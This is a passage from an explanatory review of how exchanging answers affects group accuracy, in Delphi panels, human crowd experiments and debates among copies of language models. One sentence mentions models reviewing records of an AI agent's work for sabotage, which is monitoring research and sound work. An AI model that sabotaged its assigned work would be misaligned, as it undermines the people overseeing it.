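In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Each person gave three estimates. Between estimates, people in the network conditions saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, but they knew nothing about the shape of the network.

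In the decentralised networks, each of the 40 members was connected to four others. In the centralised networks, one randomly chosen person was connected to all 39 others, who were connected only to that person. The 39 therefore saw only that person's estimate, presented as an average. As a control, a third set of people revised their estimates on their own.

Becker and colleagues measured errors in standard deviations of the first answers so they could combine results from different questions. The table gives the average error of the group's mean.

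| Condition | First estimate | Third estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No feedback | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Centralised, central person's answer on the truth's side of the mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person's answer on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The error of the mean fell in 12 of the 13 decentralised networks. It barely changed when people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, so reconsideration by itself is unlikely to explain the improvement. The spread of answers fell by about 43%, while the error of the mean fell by only about 10%. Dalkey had also found that answers converged more than accuracy improved.

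In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central person's estimate. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central person who says 105 pulls the group in the right direction, and so does one who says 120, even though 120 is less accurate than the group's mean. One who says 70 pulls it the wrong way. Averaged over all questions, centralised networks showed no reliable gain or loss, because the helpful and harmful cases roughly cancelled out.

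An ordinary Delphi panel is closer to the decentralised network, since everyone sees the same summary and nobody's answer gets more prominence than the others. If the organiser circulated one expert's estimate to the rest, the panel would be much more like the centralised network.

### Why stubborn people matter

If everyone in a decentralised group were equally willing to compromise, the mean would stay roughly where it started. Becker and colleagues explained the improvement with a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. A person whose estimate is *x* sees others' estimates with an average of *m* and then answers

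αx + (1 − α)m

The weight α measures how strongly a person sticks to their first answer. It is 1 for someone who doesn't change their answer at all and 0 for someone who copies the average.

Suppose everyone sees the mean of the whole group. Averaging the formula over all the members then gives

new mean = old mean + Cov(α, x)

The last term is the covariance between stubbornness and estimates. It is positive if people with high estimates are more stubborn, negative if people with low estimates are, and zero if the two are uncorrelated. The mean therefore moves towards the estimates of the more stubborn people. If the two swingers in the earlier example had moved halfway to the mean of 182 instead of halfway to the median, the covariance would have been −23.6 and the mean would have fallen to 158.4.

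This generalises Dalkey's explanation by letting some people be more stubborn than others. It also implies that number-only feedback makes the mean more accurate if the more stubborn people pull it towards the truth by less than twice its original error. A larger shift would leave the mean further from the truth, on the other side.

In the 2017 experiment, the condition usually held in decentralised networks. People with larger errors made larger revisions. Part of this is expected, because someone with a large error is often also far from the average and so can move further towards it. Becker (2018) reports in his dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, that the correlation between error and revision was 0.41, and 0.25 after allowing for distance from the neighbours' average. Accurate people therefore revised less than that distance alone would predict.

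Groups in which accurate people more strongly resisted changing their estimates also improved more. This follows largely from arithmetic, as the covariance formula shows, so it does not establish why accurate people resist. Confidence is a plausible reason, since earlier research found that more confident people tend to be more accurate. However, the experimenters did not manipulate anyone's stubbornness, and by the same arithmetic, a group whose most stubborn members were mistaken would move away from the truth.

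The median can also improve because people who see averages tend to converge on the mean of the first answers, which may be closer to the truth than the median if most people guess too low and a few guess very high. Moving towards the mean could have improved the median in 21 of 24 cases on questions that asked for a count or a price, but in only 18 of 35 on questions that asked for a percentage, where very high guesses are impossible.

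The slight improvement Lorenz and colleagues observed fits this account. RAND's students saw the median instead of the mean, so their gains need another explanation. The choice of average to report can therefore affect the result even when the panel and questions are the same.

Becker used a simulation based on data from earlier experiments to argue that Lorenz and colleagues' Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain of the expected size. If he is right, feedback may still have helped, but by too little for an experiment with 12 groups of 12 to detect.

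### Later tests

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already offered a way to reconcile the conflicting results. In its simple mathematical model, which reproduced an earlier experiment, whether influence helped or harmed a crowd depended on how diverse and how accurate the group was at the start.

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, tested this idea on a larger scale. They first reanalysed three earlier experiments on the exchange of numbers, including those of 2011 and 2017, and found that the group's mean had improved in 61% of trials. They then preregistered a new experiment with 100 groups of 20 people. Each group answered one question, and its members saw a list of the others' estimates and their average before each of four revisions. Only 45% of the groups improved, which is not statistically distinguishable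 from 50%.

Becker and colleagues declined to say why the earlier benefit had disappeared, since chance could explain it. The new experiment found no reliable overall gain, but it did support the proposed mechanism. Groups tended to improve when their more accurate members resisted changing their answers, and to get worse when their less accurate members did. Whether accurate people tend to resist more may therefore depend on the questions or the people, so an organiser cannot assume that they will.

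In the same experiment, another 100 groups discussed their question in a chat room. To predict how these groups would do, Becker and colleagues calculated φ, the share of members whose first answers lie on the same side of the mean as the truth. The answers 95, 105, 110, 200 and 400, for example, have a mean of 182. If the truth is 100, three of the five answers are on the right side and φ is 0.6, but if the truth is 300, only two are and φ is 0.4. When one random member gains extra influence, φ is the chance that this person will pull the group in the right direction.

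Discussion improved the mean in 69% of trials when φ was above one half and in 40% when it was below. The value of φ made little difference in groups that exchanged only numbers, presumably because a number alone gives nobody much extra influence. In the chat rooms, the group was more likely to improve when its most talkative member had started on the same side of the mean as the true answer. Talkative people were no more accurate than quiet ones, so a discussion could resemble the centralised network of 2017 with a central person picked, in effect, at random.

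The choice of questions also affects such comparisons. In the earlier experiments, most of the group's initial estimates were on the same side of the mean as the true answer in 63% of trials. Becker and colleagues chose questions for which this would happen about half the time. A study that happens to use favourable questions can make discussion look reliably helpful.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, showed that concentrated influence can be an advantage. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and 687 group estimates, and checked whether each question's first answers followed a symmetrical bell curve or a lopsided distribution with a long tail of high guesses. Groups had smaller errors with evenly spread influence when the first answers were symmetrical, and with concentrated influence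 when they were lopsided. This qualifies Centola's (2022) view, in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, that the degree of centralisation is the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

A single wild guess can move the mean a long way, but a randomly chosen person is unlikely to be the one who made it. In the same five-answer example, the true value is 100 and the mean is 182. If the group's final answer gives one-third of the weight to one random member's answer and two-thirds to the mean, choosing the member who said 95, 105 or 110 lowers the result to between 153 and 158. Choosing the member who said 200 raises it to 188, and choosing the one who said 400 raises it to about 255. Three of the five choices therefore bring the result 24 to 29 closer to the true value than the mean was, but the worst choice moves it about 73 further away.

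This advantage arises because the reanalysis took the mean as the group's answer. An organiser worried about wild guesses can report the median instead, as RAND did. In the example, the median is 110 from the start, which is closer to 100 than any of the five weighted results and doesn't require giving anyone extra influence.

The amount of detail people see seems to matter less. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) compared groups that saw all the shared estimates with groups that saw only their average, and found similar gains in accuracy.

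An organiser can check how lopsided a panel's first answers are before sending the numbers back, even without knowing the correct answer. Almaatouq and colleagues note that similar tasks tend to produce similar distributions, so a group that often answers the same kind of question could use past results to decide how to share its estimates. It is harder to check whether the panel's stubborn members deserve their influence, because that requires questions with known answers that closely resemble the real ones. The resemblance matters because, in the 2017 experiment, a person's error on one type of question was almost unrelated to their error on another, with average correlations of 0.03 to 0.04.

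## Showing language models each other's answers

When language models read each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, their average accuracy rises only if more of them switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measures how these exchanges affect individual answers and the vote, and proposes a mathematical model of why debate often improves little on the first-round vote.

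### Debate against the first-round vote

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and then five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, both small models with public parameters, on seven sets of questions. Two sets covered arithmetic and school mathematics (GSM8K, a standard collection of word problems). Four were multiple-choice tests of medicine, formal logic, common sense and the likely continuation of a passage. For the last set, the models had to pick which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Fully connected debate, in which every copy reads all five responses, lasted two, three or five rounds. The table gives average accuracy over the seven sets.

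| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| First-round vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For both models, the first-round vote had the highest average, although even a two-round debate produces three times as many answers as the vote uses. Longer debates scored lower than shorter ones. Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently outperformed a single copy of the model, but Qwen's averages after three and five rounds are below the single copy's.

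They also tried two other ways of connecting the copies. When each copy read only some of the others, the best averages were 73.3% for Qwen and 69.9% for Llama, close to fully connected debate. When one central copy combined the responses and wrote the update, averages fell to 65.5–66.7% for Qwen and as low as 56.7% for Llama. A mistake by the central copy reaches the whole group, much as a badly placed central person misled the centralised networks of people.

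Much of the gap between voting and debate comes from the two mathematics sets, arithmetic and GSM8K. On arithmetic, one copy of Qwen was right 81.4% of the time, the first-round vote 99%, and the vote after two rounds of debate only 76%. Without the two sets, two-round debate averages 70.3% for Qwen, slightly ahead of the first-round vote at 69.1%. For Llama, debate still trails the first-round vote, 64.7% to 66.1%.

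Debate beat the vote in several cases. Qwen's score rose from 83.0% with the vote to 85.7% with debate on common-sense questions, a gain of 8 questions out of 300, and from 79.4% to 80.5% on medicine, a gain of 3 out of 272. When the copies taking the medical test were told to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician or a programmer, debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. Llama's largest gain, from 49.7% to 54.0%, came on the preference test, where guessing would score 50%. Differences this small could be chance. Choi and colleagues also tested nine combinations of network and length for debate, so comparing the best of them with a single vote favors debate.

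The result can also depend on how a program extracts the final answer from each response. When Choi and colleagues told the copies to end with the answer in a fixed format, a vote on Qwen's first-round answers scored 94.0% on GSM8K, and two rounds of debate scored 88.7%. When they used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' 2023 work instead, the vote scored 67.0% and debate scored 75.3%. Choi and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to debate may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

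### A model in which debate is neutral

Choi and colleagues represent a copy's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer (the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution). The copy gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. Each answer it reads, including its own previous one, adds one to that answer's count.

Suppose the right answer has a count of *a* out of a total of *s*, so the copy is right with probability p = a/s. It then reads N answers, of which C are right. Its new probability of being right is

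(a + C) / (s + N)

If all the copies started with the same counts, each of the N answers is right with probability p, so C averages Np. Since a = sp, the expected new probability is

(sp + Np) / (s + N) = p

The same calculation applies in the next round. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. In any one debate the copies may become more or less accurate, but these changes average out over many debates, so a copy's expected accuracy stays the same.

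The proof requires that the average belief of the copies an agent reads equals its own belief. Identical copies that all read the same answers satisfy this condition. Copies arranged in a ring or a line can violate it after one round, because neighbours have then read different answers.

The earlier example of five answerers who are each right with probability 0.6 shows what happens to the vote. Suppose each copy starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. After it reads five answers, its counts total 10.

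| Right answers among the first five | Chance of this result | Each copy's new chance of being right | Chance that the new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% | 94.2% |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 60% | 66.7% |

Individual accuracy is still 60%. The chance that two copies agree has risen from 52% to 54.4%, but the vote's accuracy has fallen from 68.3% to 66.7%. The five copies made independent mistakes before the exchange, but now they have all read the same five answers, so an unlucky first round lowers every copy's chance of being right at once.

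Self-revision also leaves expected accuracy unchanged in this model. A copy that reads only its own previous answer adds one count to that answer, which keeps its expected accuracy at 60% and its errors independent of the other copies', so the vote's accuracy stays at 68.3%. In the notation used earlier, pooling adds 8.3 percentage points (V − A), self-revision adds nothing (S − V), and exchange subtracts about 1.5 points (D − S).

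The theorem applies only to individual accuracy, and an exchange can still change the accuracy of the vote. If each copy starts with counts of 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so that it is right with probability 0.4, one exchange raises the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. Exchange moves the vote's accuracy toward that of a single copy, which is an improvement only when the vote was less accurate than a single copy, as it is here.

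### Where real debates depart from the model

To check the prediction, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the five copies from round to round. It barely changed on most of the question sets. Between the first and fifth rounds of debate, the accuracy of Qwen's copies went from 79.0% to 78.7% on the passage test and from 82.3% to 83.4% on common sense, but it fell steadily from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

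These figures begin after the first exchange, and the largest changes had already happened by then. One copy of Qwen working alone averaged 81.4% on arithmetic, but the debating copies averaged 54.0% after reading each other's responses once. That 27-point drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance. On GSM8K, accuracy was 87.1% for one copy alone and 77.4% for the debating copies. Llama's copies also lost eight to ten points on both sets.

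Bertalanič and Fortuna recorded how often individual copies of a model switched from right answers to wrong ones, and vice versa, on arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers. After reading their peers' answers, copies of Qwen2.5-7B abandoned a right answer 6.9% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18.8% of the time. Copies of Ministral-3-8B abandoned a right answer 70.0% of the time and corrected a wrong one 10.7% of the time. At those rates, accuracy tends to rise only if fewer than 73% of Qwen's answers, or 13% of Ministral's, are right beforehand. Qwen's answers improved on balance, but exchanging them still wasn't worthwhile. A vote after debate was right on 58.8% of the problems, compared with 61.0% after self-revision and 63.2% after reading rationales about unrelated problems.

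Other experiments also find that accuracy can rise or fall over rounds. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning with Qwen3-8B, accuracy gradually declined as the number of rounds increased. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), in which three models debated 50 graduate-level science questions, accuracy and agreement both rose until about the fourth round. How expected accuracy changes over rounds therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, and no change is only one possible result.

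The counting model also produces far too little agreement. With starting counts of 3 and 2, the chance that a given pair of the five copies agrees never exceeds about 58%, however many rounds they run. Smaller starting counts would make the copies follow each other more closely, but would raise that limit only to about 66%. In the counting model, a copy keeps drawing answers at random in proportion to its counts, whereas a real language model that sees a majority often settles on the majority's answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three copies for twelve rounds. Among groups that initially disagreed, 94% to 99% became unanimous, compared with about 36% of those whose members revised alone.

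A more basic limitation is that the model counts answers and ignores their content. A wrong answer with an obvious arithmetic error counts as much as a right answer with a clear proof. The theorem therefore cannot show that reasons are useless, because copies in the model cannot recognise a good reason.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds that possibility by giving each copy a "private critique" of what it has read, which contributes extra counts. In the five-copy example, suppose the critique adds one count, which goes to the right answer with probability *r*. Expected accuracy after the exchange is (3 + 3 + *r*)/11, which rises to 61.8% if *r* is 0.8, stays at 60% if *r* is 0.6 and falls to 58.2% if *r* is 0.4. Debate therefore helps the average copy if its critique picks the right answer more often than its first attempt did. Whether models can do this has to be tested, and *Learning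 from Self-Debate* uses training to make them better at it. Zhu and colleagues show that expected accuracy also rises if copies give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right.

There is some evidence that the content of a response matters. Batra and colleagues found that showing copies of Qwen3.5-9B their peers' reasoning without the final answers moved them about twice as far towards the peers' option as showing them the answers alone. This doesn't show that the copies judged the reasoning well. In another test, the researchers made copies answer immediately after reading their peers' responses. Of the Qwen copies that went on to change their answers in debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, before writing any reasoning of their own, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answers when revising alone.

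*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a more optimistic theory, in which a group with at least one response that strongly fits the truth will be more accurate in the next round than a group without one. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the martingale result averages over lucky and unlucky first rounds, while the optimistic result compares them. In the counting model, too, each extra right answer in the table above raises every copy's chance of being right in the next round by ten percentage points.

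The theorem applies most directly to questions with a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and its quality is a matter of degree, so revision could improve the work without contradicting the theorem. Choi and colleagues tested one open-ended task, summarising news articles, and found little change over three rounds. They used only 30 articles and scored the summaries by their overlap with reference summaries, a measure that may miss improvements in quality.

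### Protecting right answers and following the majority

If debate is neutral because corrections and new mistakes cancel out, preventing some of the mistakes should help. Choi and colleagues first tested this with an oracle variant that used the answer key. A copy that gave the right answer in any round kept it from then on, while copies with wrong answers continued to revise. After five rounds, Qwen's average reached 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for the matching ordinary debate and 76.9% for the first-round vote. On formal logic it rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. The oracle variant beat the vote on six of the seven sets, but on arithmetic it scored 94% to the vote's 99%.

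The oracle method works only on questions whose answers are already known, and its score overstates what debate could achieve. A copy guessing between two options has a 50% chance of being right on the first attempt and a 75% chance of being right at least once in two attempts, so keeping only the successes raises the score even if the copy has learned nothing. Still, the oracle result shows that some copies often produce the right answer at some point and that ordinary debate then loses it.

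Two practical variants replace the answer key with the majority's answer. In Conformist, a copy that agrees with the previous round's majority keeps its answer. In Follower, each copy has a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer and otherwise answers again. With these rules, Qwen averaged between 74.4% and 76.3%, depending on the network and the number of rounds. All of these averages were higher than those of ordinary debate but lower than the 76.9% from voting on the first answers.

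Both rules limit how far the group can move from its early majority, which was more accurate than the answer ordinary debate reached. The improvement is therefore not evidence that conformity makes debate more accurate. A developer who wants to keep the first-round majority answer can get it by voting, without running the debate.

### Giving in to a wrong majority

A copy that joins the majority may find the majority's answer convincing or may merely repeat it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the models' internals to try to distinguish the two. They used questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact, which they call the bridge. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model needs to identify Spain, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, Madrid.

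Each model first answered alone, and only the facts it got right went on to the next stage. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without reasons, and the model answered again. The design resembles Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke.

Ni and Zou examined each model as it began its second answer, using a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate the activity in its intermediate layers into a ranked list of words it was disposed to produce. They checked how often the original bridge ranked among the top 100 words or word fragments, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated bridge. A score of 0 means the original bridge was no more detectable than the unrelated one. In a second version, they hid the model's own first answer. The table gives results with three peers, and the bridge scores are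 for cases where the model gave in.

| Model | Gave in | Bridge score | Gave in, own answer hidden | Bridge score, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Models that switched to the majority's answer often still represented the original bridge internally. When models could see their own earlier answers, nearly all of these cases involved birthplaces or universities, because three of the four models never switched on questions about capitals. The score remained positive when the earlier answers were out of view, so the models were working out the bridge, a premise of the right answer, from the question rather than simply copying it from their earlier answers.

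The bridge score does not show that a model believed its original answer. To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the bridge's signal in models that had given in. With the best setting, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% respectively for an unrelated bridge. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. A low score is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator told the models to report a particular answer whatever they believed, three of the four scored 0.04 or lower, although no one had tried to persuade them.

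Qwen3.5-4B switched to another model's answer more than ten times as often when the prompt left out its own previous answer, while Llama switched less often. Two debates with the same models and questions could therefore reach very different levels of agreement depending on whether the prompt includes each model's previous answer.

Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely for three rounds. They tried taking a vote on the answers the lens ranked highest instead of the answers the copies stated. In the first round, voting on the stated answers was at least as accurate for every model.

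In the second round, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B's vote fell from 78% to 30%, before recovering to 44% in the third. Conformity does not explain the drop. Of the 648 copies that had been right in the first round of debate, 414 switched to an answer that none of their peers had given, and only two adopted a peer's answer. A check for garbled output did not explain the drop either, and its cause remains unknown. Falling accuracy during a debate is therefore not enough to diagnose conformity, and an experimenter also has to check whether the new answers came from the peers.

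### Larger and newer models

Choi and colleagues repeated parts of their experiment with stronger models and again found little difference between voting and debate. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K with a first-round vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. Three copies of GPT-4 scored 87.2% on common-sense questions with a vote and 87.9% after one round of debate. On arithmetic, they scored 99.7% with a vote and 98.7% after debate. Debate could not have raised such high scores by much, but it could have lowered them substantially, and none of these debates caused a collapse like the one in the small Qwen model's arithmetic.

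Batra and colleagues used the same debate procedure with Llama 3.1 8B and two newer small models of roughly the same size, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. After three rounds, debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote among the three first-round answers for Qwen and Gemma. For Llama, the gain was 0.5 points and could have been chance. Batra and colleagues describe the vote as using equal computation, but debate used more because it continued after the first round. Debate had no clear advantage over self-revision for the same number of rounds with Qwen or Gemma. It did better with Llama because Llama's accuracy fell when its copies revised alone.

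Unanimous wrong answers increased much more than accuracy did, and were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after self-revision. When two copies give the same wrong answer and the third switches to it, the majority vote is still wrong, but readers no longer see the disagreement that was their only sign of doubt. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, three copies were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of self-revision.

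Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, looked for the questions on which debate is worth using. They compared a vote over three samples with a debate between two copies of the model, decided by a moderator. On questions that require combining several facts, debate was more accurate than the vote for Llama 3.1 8B (43.7% vs. 40.3%) but less accurate for Ministral-3-8B (47.0% vs. 49.0%). On GSM8K, debate was less accurate for Llama (60.7% vs. 83.3%) and more accurate for Ministral (79.3% vs. 74.7%), although a single answer generated without random sampling scored 90.7%.

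Llama's net gain on the multi-fact questions came entirely from the 74 on which its three samples all gave different answers. Of these, debate corrected 16 that the vote had got wrong and lost 2 that the vote had got right. On the other 226 questions, debate corrected 31 and lost 35. Complete disagreement among the first answers thus indicated where debate was unlikely to do damage, but most of the questions that debate corrected were among the other 226. Hu and colleagues state that 66% of the corrected questions had begun with a unanimous wrong vote, but their own counts give 17 out of 47, or 36%. The figure reaches 66% only if the two-to-one splits are included.

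*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for debate among copies of one model. It compared methods given similar amounts of computing time, testing Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Single answers were right 64.3% of the time. The best vote, over ten independent samples, reached 68.7%, and the best debate, with four copies and two rounds, reached 70.0%. Debate's lead over voting is 13 questions, and both figures are the best of several settings tried on the same questions, so the true difference could be smaller or absent.

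A related method, mixture of agents, did better still, reaching 71.4% with five copies per layer and four layers. One layer of copies writes answers, each copy in the next layer reads them all and writes a combined answer, and a last copy produces the final one. The copies in each layer read only the previous layer's responses, so their input does not keep growing as it does in a long debate. This result suggests that reading other responses can help copies of the same model. More rounds of debate, however, did not reliably raise scores. Wunderlich and colleagues consistently got their highest debate scores with two rounds and recommend adding copies before adding rounds.

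Groups of different models provide stronger evidence that exchanging answers improves accuracy. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in a chat room and asked them to reach a consensus. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated research papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast the 2026 football World Cup. On all four tasks, the group's consensus was more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. The consensus was closer than that average to the outcome for 31 of the 44 World Cup forecasts, and closer to the right rating for 19 of the 25 records that contained sabotage.

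Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues used the jar problem to separate the effect of seeing answers from that of discussing them. Models that saw the other two estimates without discussing them became more accurate, and groups that talked improved further. The experiment did not include models that reconsidered on their own. Groups of three copies of one model are a partial substitute because they talked under the same rules. Their consensus was no better than the average of their first answers, so extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the gains in groups of different models.

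A group can beat the average of its first answers more easily than it can beat its best member. On three of the four tasks, one model working alone was significantly more accurate than the mixed group. Gemini did better on the jar and the World Cup, and Claude did better on the research papers. A group can improve on its own average by moving towards its best member, as in the account of holdouts and swingers, and still do worse than that member. However, the best model changed from task to task, so a user could not have picked it in advance. All three were small, inexpensive models of one generation, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues leave open whether stronger models would gain as much.

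## Passing on reasons as well as answers

A panellist who sees only the group's median learns how far their answer is from it, but not why others answered differently. A rationale can reveal a fact that only one member knew or a mistake in someone's arithmetic. It can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. To show that rationales are useful, an experiment has to find a larger gain than panellists would make by seeing only the answers and trying again.

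### Written reasons and discussion at RAND

Delphi organisers usually ask panellists with outlying answers to give their reasons, as Helmer's organisers did in the automation forecast. Dalkey tested this practice on two groups of students, who answered 20 questions in three rounds and saw the median and quartiles between rounds. In one group, anyone whose second answer fell outside the middle half of the first answers also wrote down reasons, and the experimenters circulated a summary before the third round. The other group wrote reasons only in the third round, too late for other members to read them before answering.

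Dalkey concluded that writing and circulating reasons neither made the answers more accurate nor made them improve more between rounds. None of the changes in either group was statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. An earlier RAND exercise also circulated reasons, over four rounds. Its answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse, but it had no comparison group without reasons.

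Asking the outliers for reasons may be part of the problem. Dalkey's more accurate students, the holdouts, tended to be near the median, so a summary of the outliers' reasons mostly passes on the thinking of people who know less, although an outlier occasionally knows something the others don't.

In the four-round exercise, people also gave their reasons aloud. Ten graduate students worked in two groups of five, and each group answered half of the 20 questions by questionnaire and half in a meeting. In the meetings, they listed everything relevant they knew, worked out several ways to estimate the answer, judged how sound each one was and tried to agree. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the meeting's answer on 7, a difference that could be due to chance. Because participants also exchanged written reasons in the questionnaires, the exercise compares two ways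 of sharing reasons and cannot show how sharing reasons affects accuracy.

Another RAND experiment came closer to doing so. Twenty-three people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and made a final private estimate. After people saw the numbers, the group's median improved on eight questions and got worse on four. After the discussion, it changed on more questions, improving on nine and getting worse on eight.

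Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast economic indices. When two groups that had used Delphi met to discuss some of their forecasts, seven of the nine forecasts got worse. Two groups that had worked informally improved on six of nine. Dalkey thought these experiments together were good evidence that discussion has no advantage over combining people's estimates.

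### A 90-second chat

Gürçay and colleagues found a much clearer benefit. They asked University of Pennsylvania undergraduates 16 questions, such as the height of the tallest building and the percentage of Americans with a pet. Each of the three conditions had between 92 and 96 students. In one, students estimated twice on their own. In the other two, groups of eight to ten typed messages to each other for 90 seconds before making a second private estimate. The only difference between these two conditions was whether the experimenters paid for individual or group accuracy, and this had no consistent effect.

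In both discussion conditions, second estimates were significantly more accurate than first estimates on 12 of the 16 questions. On the Earth's circumference, for example, the median error in one discussion condition fell from 20,500 miles to about 7,100. Students working alone did not improve significantly on any question, and on roughly two thirds of the questions they were significantly less accurate than students who had talked.

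Second thoughts therefore cannot explain the gain, but sharing reasons may not explain it either. The chat page also showed a table of everyone's first estimates and confidence ratings, and no group saw this table without chatting.

Gürçay and colleagues' own account of the process leaves reasons out. It resembles DeGroot's averaging formula, with each person's stubbornness set by their confidence. In a group of *n* people, someone whose first estimate is *x* and who believes that *c* of the others are less accurate gives a second estimate of

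(c/n)x + (1 − c/n)M

where *M* is the median of the first estimates. In a group of ten, a student who expects to beat three others moves 70% of the way to the median. Estimates calculated with this formula were more accurate than the real first estimates on 15 of the 16 questions, and less spread out on all of them. Students could thus have improved by using only the table.

Gürçay and colleagues also found a benefit when they applied their measure of accuracy to the data of Lorenz and colleagues, whose students had seen only numbers. Both results depend on how they measured accuracy. The tests behind the 75% compare individual students' errors, which convergence alone tends to reduce.

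The chats give little sign that information accounted for the difference. Three raters sorted the messages into categories. Groups had smaller errors when members stated or changed estimates, and larger errors when they looked for an expert or questioned someone's claim. Offering information that others might lack, the category closest to a rationale, was not significantly related to accuracy. This analysis was rough, though. The raters agreed no better than chance on which messages changed an estimate, and all the categories together explained only about 3% of the variation in the groups' errors.

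Showing confidence ratings is also risky. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise. A student in the chat who mistakes a confident estimate for an informed one could follow the wrong person.

### Procedures that combine discussion with other aids

Other experiments on people have compared reasons with numbers more directly. According to Gürçay and colleagues, *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) found that feedback in the form of either statistics or arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback. Gürçay and colleagues also cite a 1974 marketing experiment by Best, in which a Delphi group given both statistics and reasons was more accurate than one given only statistics. Best's result conflicts with Dalkey's, and two small experiments are too few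 to settle the matter.

Some newer procedures keep the discussion but don't use it to settle the final answer. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a recent variant of Delphi. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* applies it to natural resource management. In its version, each expert gives a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. The organisers combine these into a group judgment, the experts discuss the results, and each may then update their own figures. The average of the updated figures is the group's answer.

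Participants in the protocol don't have to agree at the end. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which used the protocol to judge whether social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, gives this as a reason for combining the estimates mathematically. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the organisers kept scores anonymous in both rounds and used discussion to share thinking and clarify ambiguous terms, without seeking consensus.

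The horizon scan cites earlier work in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. But more accurate second-round estimates under IDEA would not by itself show that the discussion helped, since experts also see the group's figures and get another attempt. Isolating the effect of discussion would require a comparison group that goes through the same steps without it, as in RAND's test.

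The same difficulty affects the largest gains in any of these experiments on people. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) tested software that helps a small group build a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Users enter what they believe, and the software calculates what follows. Each analyst first works alone, and can see and discuss the others' work only after publishing their own. The research arm of the US intelligence agencies funded the project through one of its programs.

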